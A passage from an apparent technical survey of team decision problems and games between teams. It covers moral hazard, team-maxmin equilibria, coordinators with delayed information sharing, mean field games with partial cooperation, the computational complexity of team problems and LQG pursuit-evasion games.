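The partners can avoid both problems by splitting any output of at least 2 equally, and otherwise giving each partner the output minus 1. If they produce 1.9, each gets 0.9 and they destroy 0.1. Each partner's share then falls by the full amount of its own shortfall, and efforts of 1 are the only equilibrium. But the partners must be able to commit to destroying output. Notes on Holmström (1999) point out that such a rule is not renegotiation-proof, because after a shortfall both partners would gain by sharing the output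 they had agreed to destroy.

Rasmusen (1987) drops the assumption that members don't mind risk and proposes a lottery. If output falls short, a "massacre" contract picks one member at random to be spared and makes each of the others pay that member a heavy fine. The budget always balances, because every fine goes to another member. Risk-averse members will work to avoid the lottery, but members who care only about average income may not be deterred, because the fines don't change the average.

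**Measure more than one output.** *Joint Production in Teams* shows that a scheme can generally achieve efficiency with a balanced budget and limited losses if, and only if,

$$\frac{\sum_i a(i)}{n-1} < m,$$

where $n$ is the number of members, $a(i)$ is the number of dimensions of member $i$'s choice and $m$ is the number of dimensions of output. Ten members who each choose one level of effort need only two measures of output, but two such members need three. With a single measure the condition always fails, as Holmström's theorem requires. When it holds, almost no bad result could have come from each of the members acting alone. At least one member is therefore in the clear and can receive the others' fines.

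**Watch individual efforts.** If a monitor can see who held back, pay can depend on each member's own effort and the whole problem disappears.

**Repeating the game** can bring self-interested partners to the team's optimum. Suppose two partners split output equally every period and plan to choose an effort of 1, but switch to 1/2 forever if output ever falls below 2. A partner who cheats gets 0.625 once instead of 0.5, then 0.375 in every later period. A partner gains nothing by cheating if each period counts at least half as much as the one before it. The budget then balances and the efforts are efficient. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, which is about a single round.

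A real team may also have to find out what its members should do. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives the example of the cyclist Mark Cavendish, who complained that his team had its riders support a contender for the overall title on a day when the contender was unwell and Cavendish was strong. Outside owners and repeated play can each make riders work hard for their leader, but the team still needs them to report honestly who is strongest that day.

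## What if only some agents form a team?

Cyclists who agree on a plan also have to think about rival teams, who may predict it. This gives a team a reason to randomise that it wouldn't have without rivals.

Suppose two team members and an opponent each pick 0 or 1 at the same time. The team scores 1 if its members match each other and differ from the opponent, and 0 otherwise. The opponent wants the score to be low. How much can the team guarantee itself, even if the opponent knows the team's strategy?

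If the members don't randomise, they can guarantee nothing, because the opponent will pick whatever number they have agreed on.

If they randomise independently, they pick 1 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Their expected score is $pq$ if the opponent picks 0 and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if it picks 1. The opponent chooses the worse of these for the team, and the smaller of two numbers is at most the square root of their product:

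$$\min\{pq,\,(1-p)(1-q)\} \le \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)} \le \tfrac14.$$

The members reach 1/4 by each tossing a fair coin. They then match half the time, and differ from the opponent in half of those cases.

If both members follow the same fair coin, which the opponent can't see, they always match and score 1/2 on average. They can't guarantee more, because the chances that both pick 0 and that both pick 1 add up to at most 1, and the opponent can block the more likely one. If the opponent sees the coin, the members can again guarantee only 1/4.

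A team without an opponent never needs to randomise, because a randomised strategy can't beat the best of the deterministic strategies it mixes. The same is true against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Randomising helps here because the opponent can respond to the team's strategy but not to the random outcome.

### Team-maxmin equilibrium

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied teams of this kind in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (1997). The members randomise independently and choose the strategies that guarantee them the most:

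$$\max_{g^1,\dots,g^n}\;\min_{h}\; J(g^1,\dots,g^n,h),$$

where $h$ is the opponent's strategy. Von Stengel and Koller showed that the opponent always has a reply that completes a Nash equilibrium, which they call a team-maxmin equilibrium. In the example, all three players toss fair coins and the team scores 1/4.

No other Nash equilibrium is better for the team. In any equilibrium the opponent keeps the score as low as it can, given the members' strategies, so the team gets exactly what those strategies guarantee. That can't exceed the maximum in the formula.

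But a team-maxmin equilibrium only rules out gains from members changing strategy alone, not together. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the two members could agree to pick 1 and score 1/2 on average. The opponent would then pick 1 as well, the members would want to switch to 0, and so on. If members can change their strategies together but can't share a coin, the example has no equilibrium, because the team can guarantee only 1/4 while the opponent can't hold it below 1/2.

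The team can close this gap by coordinating before play. The members randomly draw one strategy for each of them, keep the draw secret from the opponent, and then play their parts without further contact. This lets the team choose any joint distribution over its deterministic strategies, as a single player could. In a finite game, the most the team can guarantee itself then equals the lowest payoff the opponent can hold it to, which is 1/2 here, and the strategies that achieve this value form an equilibrium.

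We can also treat the two members as a single player who picks the first number, forgets it, and then picks the second. If this player tosses a new coin for each number, it scores 1/4. If it tosses one coin beforehand to choose between the plans "0 and 0" and "1 and 1", and remembers the plan, it scores 1/2. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect memory can replace any random choice of plan with separate random choices along the way without changing how well it does, because each choice can depend on the earlier ones. A team can't always do this, since one member may not know what another has seen or done.

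### A game between coordinators

*Dynamic Games among Teams with Delayed Intra-Team Information Sharing* extends these ideas to any number of teams that act over time. Each member sees its own local state and shares it with its teammates after a delay of $d$ periods. Everyone sees all the actions and a noisy public observation of each team's state. Given the actions, the teams' states evolve independently.

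The paper's goal is to find a Team Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing the strategies of any number of its members at once. In Hi-Lo, this rules out (Low, Low).

One of its examples shows that teams may need to share secret randomness for such an equilibrium to exist. Each of team A's two members sees its own random bit and publicly announces a bit. Team A earns 1 if exactly one of them lies. Team B's two members then each guess one of the true bits, and team A loses 1 for every correct guess.

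If the same member always lies, team B can work out both bits, and team A gets $1-2=-1$. If a secret coin decides which member lies, team A still earns its 1, but each guess is right only half the time, so team A gets $1-1=0$. With independent coins, team A can guarantee at most $-1/2$, which it gets by announcing bits at random. As in the number game, there is then no equilibrium.

To analyse these games, the paper gives each team its own coordinator. A coordinator knows what all members of its team know in common, which is the public record and the members' local states from at least $d$ periods ago. Each period, it sends the members prescriptions for using the rest of their information. The coordinators play a game against each other, and its Nash equilibria correspond to the Team Nash equilibria of the original game.

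Unlike the coordinator of a team without opponents, these coordinators may have to randomise. The other teams can't see which prescriptions a coordinator has drawn, and the coordinator has to remember them because it can't reconstruct them from the record. In another of the paper's examples, the members of team A each see a bit, make one public announcement, and then guess the other's bit. The team earns 1 if both guesses are right, and another 1 if team B fails to guess the pair of bits.

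Before play, each member draws a card that says "lie" or "tell the truth" and shows it to the other. Team B learns nothing from their announcements, but the members can decode them perfectly. Team B guesses both bits correctly a quarter of the time, so team A expects 1.75. The coordinator has to know which cards it dealt so that it can tell the members what to guess.

Each coordinator has a perfect memory, so by Kuhn's theorem it can make a new random choice in each period. The real members can do the same if they share a source of random numbers that the other teams can't see. Otherwise they can make all the draws before the game starts.

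### What the coordinators can forget

A coordinator can safely forget most of its private record, keeping only the latest local states that its members have shared and the part of its recent prescriptions that still matters. Suppose the delay is two periods and local states are 0 or 1. Last period's prescription specified an action for each of the four combinations of a member's last two states. The coordinator has since learned the older state, so only two cases remain. It needs them to work out what the member's action revealed about the newer state.

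If all coordinators forget the rest but keep the whole public record, an equilibrium always exists and no equilibrium payoffs are lost, because a coordinator can randomise to replace what it forgot. The same is true, for the same reason, of individual agents with independent local states.

Problems arise when the coordinators also compress the public record. In the paper's compressed strategies, they keep a common belief about what each coordinator remembers, and the most recent public observations and actions. They need the recent actions because, as with hidden actions, the common belief alone isn't always enough for a coordinator to know what to conclude after an unexpected action.

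One can look for equilibria in such strategies by working backwards, one period and one belief at a time. Any solution is a Team Nash equilibrium, but a solution may not exist. The paper's counterexample is the flipping game between Alice and Bob, each a team of one, with an idle period added before Bob's choice. By the time Bob chooses, his compressed record no longer contains Alice's last action, so he can't respond to it as he could without the idle period, and the equilibrium disappears.

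The paper identifies two cases where an equilibrium in compressed strategies does exist. Suppose the delay is one period, and an arrow runs from one team to another if the first team's state or actions directly affect the second team's state, observations or payoff. An equilibrium exists if, whenever arrows lead from one team to another and back, the public can work out one period later what the states of all the teams involved were. A team with a secret state can then mislead only teams whose actions don't affect it, so it has no reason to mislead them. Alice and Bob fail this test because they affect each other's payoffs and Alice's state is secret.

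The other case allows any delay, but it requires that nobody's actions affect the states or the public observations, and that no team's payoff depend on its own state. The teams can then ignore their private information. Ouyang and colleagues have a similar result for individual agents.

### Two opposed teams

Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, study two teams with exactly opposite interests. They allow many more information structures, including ones in which team members never share what they see. The upper value of the game is the lowest cost that the minimising team can guarantee, and the lower value is the highest cost that the maximising team can guarantee. These values can differ, as they do in the number game, because the members of each team randomise independently.

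Kartik and colleagues again replace each team with one virtual player who chooses prescriptions. They then consider an expanded game in which both virtual players also see each other's past prescriptions. Nobody's prescriptions stay hidden after use, so both players always agree on the common belief. One can therefore solve the expanded game backwards:

$$V_t(\pi) = \min_{\gamma^1}\max_{\gamma^2}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[c_t(X_t,A_t) + V_{t+1}\big(\eta_t(\pi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2,Z_{t+1})\big)\,\Big|\,\pi,\gamma^1,\gamma^2\Big].$$

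Here $c_t$ is the cost in period $t$, $\gamma^1$ stands for all the prescriptions of the minimising team and $\gamma^2$ for those of the maximising team. This program gives the upper value of the expanded game. Swapping the minimum and the maximum gives the lower value.

Making prescriptions visible can change a game's equilibria, as in the guessing game, but in a zero-sum game it still gives useful bounds:

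$$\text{lower value} \le \text{expanded lower value} \le \text{expanded upper value} \le \text{upper value}.$$

The last inequality holds because the minimising team can still play its best original strategy in the expanded game, ignoring the opponent's prescriptions. An opponent that knows this strategy learns nothing from seeing the team's prescriptions, because it could have calculated them. So the minimising team can guarantee at least as low a cost as in the original game. The same argument with the roles reversed gives the first inequality. If the original game has a Team Nash equilibrium, all four values are equal.

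The program for the minimising team also gives the exact upper value, and a strategy that achieves it, if the common belief depends on that team's prescriptions but not on the opponents'. The team can then update the belief without knowing the opponents' prescriptions. This condition holds when the opponents all have the same information and the minimising team has it too, or when the opponents' private observations become public after one period.

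### Signals that the enemy can read

Kartik and colleagues apply this to a team that has to choose between signalling and secrecy. One of two sites is vulnerable. A scout knows which one, and a teammate can defend one site. The scout can signal with one of two actions, but the attacker also sees them. A blanket attack on both sites does little damage if the defender is at the vulnerable one. A targeted attack on the vulnerable site does serious damage wherever the defender is, but an attacker that targets the wrong site has to stay inactive for a while.

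If both sites are equally likely to be vulnerable, the computed strategy has the scout reveal quite a lot. The defender gets useful information, and the attacker is still too unsure to risk a targeted attack. When the common belief that one site is vulnerable reaches 0.72, the scout acts nearly the same way whichever site is vulnerable, so it reveals almost nothing.

The scout faces this trade-off because it shares no secrets with the defender. If the two shared a secret coin flip, the scout could encrypt its signal, like the players with the cards, although the attacker could still learn something by watching where the defender goes. Kartik and colleagues expect their approach to extend to shared randomness with some changes.

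A team may also learn from its opponent. In *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy* (Falco, 2026), an opponent knows something that the team's members don't and reveals some of it by how it acts. For example, hunters who can't talk may learn each other's positions from the way their prey runs. But the prey may mislead them if it knows that they will follow its movements.

Suppose two team members each want their action to match an unknown $x$, and each sees $x$ with some noise. The opponent knows $x$ exactly and takes a public action $w$. It loses $\delta^2/2$ if $w$ differs from $x$ by $\delta$, and it gains the team's total squared error.

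The members commit to a rule that gives weight $\tau$ to $w$ and weight $1-\tau$ to their own observation. A deviation of $\delta$ shifts each action by $\tau\delta$, so it adds $2\tau^2\delta^2$ to the team's expected loss. The opponent gains nothing by lying if

$$2\tau^2\delta^2 \le \tfrac12\delta^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau \le \tfrac12.$$

The opponent will lie if the members copy $w$, but it will tell the truth if they give $w$ a weight of 1/2, or very slightly less so that it isn't indifferent. The members' squared error then falls to a quarter of the variance of the noise. Falco proves that this is the team's best rule when the observations are more precise than what the members knew about $x$ beforehand. Copying $w$ would work only if the opponent cared at least four times as much about its own task.

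The members have to commit, because after seeing a truthful $w$ each would rather copy it. In this report's terms, the team must be non-strategic towards its opponent. If the opponent breaks ties in the team's favour, the team does at least as well by committing as it would in an equilibrium where both sides choose simultaneously and the members randomise independently.

Shared coins don't matter in this model, because each member's error counts separately, so the total doesn't depend on whether the errors are correlated. Where the best rule adds private noise with standard deviation $s$, two members can often get the same total squared error without noise if one acts $s$ above the rule's average and the other $s$ below it. This doesn't work in the number game, where members score only if they match.

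### When the team doesn't trust the odds

The methods so far assume that both sides start with the same probabilities. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (Aggarwal and How, 2026) drops this assumption for games such as capture the flag, where the Red team knows where its flag is and the Blue team doesn't. A Blue strategy that is best on average for given probabilities can do very badly if those probabilities are wrong.

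Suppose, for example, that Blue can search one side and thinks that the flag is on the right with probability 0.6. A search of the left always finds a flag that is there, while a search of the right finds it only half the time. These are three ways Blue might choose:

| What Blue wants | Chance that it searches left | Chance of success if the flag is on the left | Chance of success if the flag is on the right |
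|---|---|---|---|
| The best average result | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The best worst-case result | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The smallest worst-case regret | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Regret is the difference between Blue's result and the best it could have done if it had known where the flag was. In the last row, regret is 1/3 whichever side the flag is on. Aggarwal and How propose that the less-informed team minimise its worst-case regret over all possibilities except those that were very unlikely at the start. In their capture-the-flag experiments, the resulting strategies do substantially better in the worst case than strategies from an ordinary equilibrium with fixed probabilities.

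### Large populations

In a large population, some agents may cooperate while others look after themselves. Suppose each factory in a region chooses an output $u$ and has the cost

$$\tfrac12u^2 - u + c\bar{u},$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average output and $c\bar{u}$, with $c$ between 0 and 1, is the harm from everyone's pollution. With $N$ factories, a selfish owner counts only its own $1/N$ share of the average and chooses $1-c/N$. A team counts the harm to everyone and has each factory choose $1-c$. As $N$ grows, the selfish choice approaches 1, but the team's choice stays the same.

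Each factory's cost is $c-\tfrac12$ in the selfish outcome and $-\tfrac12(1-c)^2$ in the team outcome, a difference of $c^2/2$. A lone factory that leaves the team and chooses 1 also gains $c^2/2$, whatever the others are doing, because it saves that much on its own part of the cost and doesn't noticeably change the average.

Models with infinitely many agents approximate such populations when $N$ is large. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, consider agents that each steer a randomly moving state $X_t$ by choosing its drift $\alpha_t$:

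$$dX_t = \alpha_t\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t, \qquad J(\alpha;\mu) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\int_0^T\big(\tfrac12|\alpha_t|^2 + f(X_t,\mu_t)\big)dt + g(X_T,\mu_T)\Big].$$

Here $W_t$ is random noise and $\mu_t$ is the distribution of states across the population. The functions $f$ and $g$ give the costs of being in a state, along the way and at the end, given that distribution. In a mean field game, each agent takes $\mu$ as given and minimises its own cost. In equilibrium, $\mu$ must be the distribution that those choices produce. In mean field control, the team version, everyone uses the same strategy, so a change in $\alpha$ also changes $\mu$.

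### Everyone cooperates a little, or a few don't cooperate at all

Carmona and colleagues describe two ways for a population to lie between the game and the team. One makes every agent partly cooperative. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, each agent minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,J(\alpha;\mu) + \lambda\,J(\alpha;\mu^\alpha),$$

where $\mu^\alpha$ is the distribution that would result if everyone used $\alpha$. For the factories, the pollution term becomes

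$$(1-\lambda)c\bar{u} + \lambda cu = c\bar{u} + \lambda c(u-\bar{u}).$$

This is the original harm plus a charge on factories that produce more than the average, paid to those that produce less. The charges and payments add up to zero. Each factory chooses $1-\lambda c$, and the average loss compared with the team's optimum is $(1-\lambda)^2c^2/2$. Half the full charge ($\lambda=1/2$) therefore removes three-quarters of the loss.

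In the general model, the change also amounts to charging agents for their effect on everyone else, like the toll in the traffic example. Under suitable conditions, the game with the full charge has the same solution as the control problem, even though each agent still considers only its own cost. A regulator might want to raise $\lambda$ slowly to avoid abrupt changes. Carmona and colleagues prove that the equilibrium changes continuously with $\lambda$ for certain convex costs, but consider the general question difficult. They also show that raising $\lambda$ never increases the average cost if, roughly speaking, agents prefer to avoid crowds.

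The other way is to split the population: a proportion $p$ of the agents are selfish, and the rest follow the strategy that would be best if everyone followed it. Carmona and colleagues call the result a $p$-partial mean field equilibrium. They prove that one exists under fairly general conditions, and that it is unique if $p$ is small enough.

For the factories, the defectors choose 1, the others stay at $1-c$, and the average loss is $pc^2/2$. With $c=1/2$, the costs are:

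| Population | Average output | Cost to a cooperator | Cost to a defector | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 (a lone defector) | −0.125 |
| Everyone half-cooperates ($\lambda=1/2$) | 0.75 | −0.094 | (none) | −0.094 |
| Half of them defect ($p=1/2$) | 0.75 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.063 |
| Everyone defects | 1 | (none) | 0 | 0 |

Output and pollution are the same in the two middle rows, but the split population does worse. The cost $u^2/2$ rises faster at high outputs, so spreading the cutbacks evenly is cheaper. Defectors are better off than under full cooperation only while they make up less than half the population. But each factory gains 0.125 by defecting, however many others have already defected.

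The cooperators in this model don't react to the defectors. Whether they should depends on whose costs they care about. If they still want the lowest average cost for the whole population, they should stay at $1-c$, since an extra unit of output does as much harm as before. If they care only about one another, they should ignore the harm to the defectors and choose $1-(1-p)c$. With half the population defecting, the cooperators would then produce 0.75 each. Their cost would fall from 0 to about −0.031, but the population's average cost would rise from about −0.063 to −0.047.

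Carmona and colleagues define the "price of instability" as the amount an agent gains by being the only one to defect. They show that it is zero only in unusual cases, where a small change in one agent's state would not affect the others' average cost.

For the factories, the price of instability happens to equal the average loss when everyone defects. In general the two can be very different, and Carmona and colleagues point out that the temptation to defect can be tiny while the eventual damage is large. Suppose every guest at a party chooses a volume $u$ between 0 and 10 and wants to be 0.1 louder than the average, while the noise bothers everyone:

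$$\tfrac12(u-\bar{u}-0.1)^2 + \bar{u}.$$

The best outcome is for everyone to speak at volume 0. A guest who alone speaks up gains only 0.005. But every guest has the same reason to be slightly louder than the rest, so the only equilibrium is for all of them to shout at volume 10, which leaves each guest 10 worse off than if they had all kept quiet.

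## Which problem is harder to compute?

Games with opponents are harder than team problems in the worst case, but no fast method solves every team problem either. The difficulty also depends on the goal, since finding an equilibrium is often easier than finding the best strategies. Computer scientists compare difficulty by how fast the work grows as the problem's description gets longer.

### What makes a team hard

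In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a reissue of a 2000 conference paper, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) ask whether the team in a given model with $T$ periods can earn at least a given target $K$ on average. Each member remembers its own observations, and $T$ is smaller than the number of states.

The answer depends on how many agents there are and what they see:

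- For one agent that sees the state, the question is in P, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the description's length (polynomial time).
- For one agent that sees the state imperfectly, it is complete for PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.
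- For two or more agents with private observations, it is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), the class of questions where every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. Here the proof is the team's strategies, written out for every possible record.

P is smaller than NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every team problem. Bernstein and colleagues expect any exact method to take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

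Their proof turns a puzzle about tiling a square floor into a team problem. The tiles come in several types, with rules for which types may lie next to each other and which goes in the corner. Each of two team members sees a randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it. They lose 1 if they name different tiles for the same position or break one of the rules, and otherwise they get 0. Neither knows which position the other saw, so they can be sure of 0 only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole floor.

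The members see their positions one binary digit at a time. A floor with $2^{20}$ squares on each side takes only 80 periods, but the members have to agree on a tile for each of about a trillion squares. A single agent that saw both positions could just name two tiles that fit. Nobody's action affects what anyone sees, so a team problem can be this hard without any signalling.

The problem stays NEXP-complete for three or more members whose observations together reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues prove this by adding a third member who sees everything but can do nothing, and so doesn't help the other two.

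Some team problems are easier to solve. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers members who each control and observe a separate part of the state, and whose observations together reveal all of it. Their problem is NP-complete, where NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the members also have a single common goal to reach and every action carries the same penalty, the problem is in P.

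### What opponents add

In *Competition adds complexity* (2007), Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether one team has strategies that give all its members a positive expected payoff whatever the other team does. With at least two agents on each team, this problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle. This class extends NEXP with instant answers to NP questions, including exponentially long ones.

The oracle is useful because checking the proof now takes more work. After guessing the first team's strategies, an algorithm must still check whether the opponents have a damaging reply. Their replies are also exponentially long, so the algorithm writes out the whole game tree and queries the oracle to determine whether such a reply exists.

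| Who has to decide | Question | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that sees the state | Can it earn at least $K$? | P |
| One agent that sees the state imperfectly | Can it earn at least $K$? | PSPACE |
| A team whose members react only to their latest observation | Can every member expect a positive payoff? | NP |
| A team whose members remember their observations | Can it earn at least $K$? | NEXP |
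| A team with opponents, all of whom remember their observations | Can every member of the team expect a positive payoff whatever the opponents do? | NEXP with an NP oracle |

The problem is also NP-complete for a single agent that reacts only to its latest observation, so the single-agent and team problems differ in complexity only when the agents have memory.

The last question in the table rules out randomising and is not about equilibrium. In the number game from the previous section, the answer would be no, even though two members who share a secret coin can guarantee 1/2. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen reaches the same complexity class for two competing teams under one definition of rational competition.

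Adding an opponent doesn't always move a problem into a harder class. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) shows that deciding whether a team can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is in NP. An algorithm can guess the team's strategy and the opponent's best reply together, because the paper gives a quick test that proves the reply is the best one. This avoids using an NP oracle to check whether any of the opponent's exponentially many replies defeats the strategy.

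### Finding any equilibrium

Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so the task is to find one. If players may not randomise, even deciding whether an equilibrium exists can be hard. *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that, for games with a changing state, this decision is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, even if the players see nothing as they play.

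Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, complete the picture for teams with opposed interests whose members act once, at the same time, and randomise independently:

| Players on each side | Finding an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| One against one | In P |
| Two or more against one | Complete for CLS |
| Two or more against two or more | Complete for PPAD |

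PPAD contains search problems in which a solution must exist because it lies at the end of a path through an exponentially large network. CLS is a smaller class of problems solvable by improving a continuous function step by step, though this may take exponentially many steps. Finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game is also complete for PPAD, so having only two opposed objectives doesn't make the problem easier once each side has two independent members. The result holds even if the players accept an error that shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. Whether it holds for a fixed error is still an open question.

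These games involve neither time nor private information. Without an opponent, a two-member team with a table of all its payoffs could find its optimum by picking the largest entry. Against an opponent, finding the team's best equilibrium, called the team-maxmin equilibrium, is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Finding any one equilibrium is CLS-complete and probably easier.

### When linear equations are enough

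Private information doesn't always make a team's problem hard. Ho and Chu showed that in a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) team, linear strategies are optimal if each member knows everything known to the members whose actions affect its observations. Control theorists call this information structure partially nested.

Subtracting the effects of those actions leaves a static team, in which every person-by-person optimum is also optimal for the team, by Radner's theorem. It is therefore enough to find coefficients that make the members' strategies best responses to each other, which means solving a system of linear equations. If ten members each choose one number based on five observations, there are 50 equations for 50 coefficients. The tiling problem is also static, but its members choose between separate tile types, so it lacks the convexity that makes this method work.

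Information is partially nested, for example, if members share everything after one period and actions take a period to affect what others see. If sharing takes two periods, information generally isn't partially nested, because a member may see the effects of an action before learning what the action was based on.

### Estimates of estimates

Opponents have no reason to share what they know, so each has to estimate the other's estimates. Suppose each of two players sees $x$ plus its own error, and $x$ and the errors are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If player 1 sees $y$, it estimates $x$ as $y/2$. It expects player 2's estimate to be $y/4$, and player 2's estimate of player 1's estimate to be $y/8$. These levels of estimates never end, but they are easy to compute because each is a fixed multiple of $y$. Over many periods, however, each level can weigh past observations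 differently, so a player may have to keep a separate running estimate for each level.

In *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information*, Guan, Shames and Summers (2026) add the levels one at a time. In their game, a pursuer tries to get close to an evader, and each has its own noisy measurement of their relative position. Both know the model, including how noisy the other's sensor is, and both use linear strategies.

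If the evader does nothing, the pursuer has an ordinary one-agent problem and needs to track only the $n$ numbers that describe the state. The evader then responds by tracking both the state and the pursuer's estimate of it, which takes $2n$ numbers. The pursuer's next response takes $3n$. In round $k$, the pursuer tracks $(2k-1)n$ numbers and the evader tracks $2kn$.

In the main test, two spacecraft start 100 metres apart in low Earth orbit, and $n$ is 4. The pursuer's average cost is 97.40 if the evader does nothing and 107.54 after the evader's first response. The value of the game in linear strategies lies between these numbers, because the pursuer's lowest cost against any fixed evader can't be above the value and the evader's best result against any fixed pursuer can't be below it. The two costs meet at 104.52 after 11 rounds. With a slightly lower penalty on the evader's effort, close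 to the point where the evader could destabilise the system, convergence takes 40 rounds, but the value rises only to 105.24.

Nobody has proved that the rounds always converge, but higher levels seem to matter little. In 1,000 randomly generated stable systems, Guan and colleagues measured how strongly the players could influence and observe these estimates. On average, more than 80% of the measures were below 0.0001. Deception also achieved little in the spacecraft tests. Letting the evader jam the pursuer's sensor raised the cost by 0.5% when the two were equally capable, and by 1.3% when the pursuer had a noisier sensor and was harder to manoeuvre.

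### Cutting the regress short

*Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* keeps only one estimate of the state per player. Each player assumes that the opponent's estimate equals its own. In the example with $y$, player 1 would take player 2's estimate to be $y/2$, twice what it should expect.

The method alternates between a forward pass and a backward pass. The forward pass computes how the players should update their estimates, given their rules for acting. The backward pass starts from the last period and computes how the players should act, given their updating rules. The passes repeat until neither changes the result. This repetition is needed because each player's actions disturb the other's estimate, which makes the two passes depend on each other. With one agent they would be independent, and running each once would be enough.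 This method also has no proof of convergence, though it converged in the tests.

The paper compares it with best-response dynamics in a simpler pursuit on a plane. These are the average costs to the pursuer:

| Sensors | Evader does nothing | All levels of estimates | One estimate each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally noisy | 0.002625 | 0.002895 | 0.002872 |
| Pursuer's almost exact, evader's almost useless | 0.001092 | 0.001092 | 0.001193 |
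| Pursuer's almost useless, evader's almost exact | 3.858 | 4.024 | 3.862 |

The penalty on the evader's effort differs between rows, so costs can be compared only within a row. The last two columns differ by about 1%, 9% and 4% (the paper gives the middle figure as 8%). The paper concludes that the short method is highly effective, especially when the sensors are similar.

That seems right for similar sensors, but the total cost doesn't show that the short method misses almost all of the well-informed evader's advantage in the last row. That evader adds 0.166 to the cost when the players use all levels, but only 0.004 when they use one. In the middle row, the evader can achieve almost nothing, yet the short method still raises the cost, probably because the pursuer prepares for an evader as well informed as itself.

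For large populations, Başar recommends the mean field games of the previous section, in which each agent avoids the regress by solving a one-agent problem. In a finite population, the same strategies form an approximate equilibrium, and the most any agent can gain by deviating shrinks to zero as the population grows.

### Learning without a model

Agents that don't know the model have to learn from experience, and shared information can make this much easier. Başar describes a scheme in which a coordinator collects the agents' states and announces the average. Each agent can then improve its strategy by trial and error (reinforcement learning) as if it were alone. An agent that can't calculate how its cost depends on its strategy can estimate this by trying small changes to the strategy. Further study is needed to determine how much data such methods require.

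In Hi-Lo, one can calculate how often independent learners end up at the worse equilibrium. Suppose each member steadily adjusts its probability of choosing High in the direction that raises the payoff, at a speed proportional to the gain. If the probabilities differ from 1/3 by $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, they change according to

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt}=3\delta, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}=3\varepsilon,$$

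as long as they stay between 0 and 1. The sum $\varepsilon+\delta$ therefore moves away from zero. The members end at (High, High) if their probabilities add up to more than 2/3 at the start, and at (Low, Low) if they add up to less. If every starting pair is equally likely, the members end at (Low, Low) with probability $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23\right)^2=\tfrac29$. If (High, High) paid 9 instead of 2, this probability would fall to 1/50.

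With opposed teams, learners may never converge. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work by Kalogiannis and others in which several natural learning rules fail to converge with two players on each side. Their own result helps explain why, because it implies that a learning rule that always reached an equilibrium quickly in such games would give a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, which most computer scientists think is impossible.
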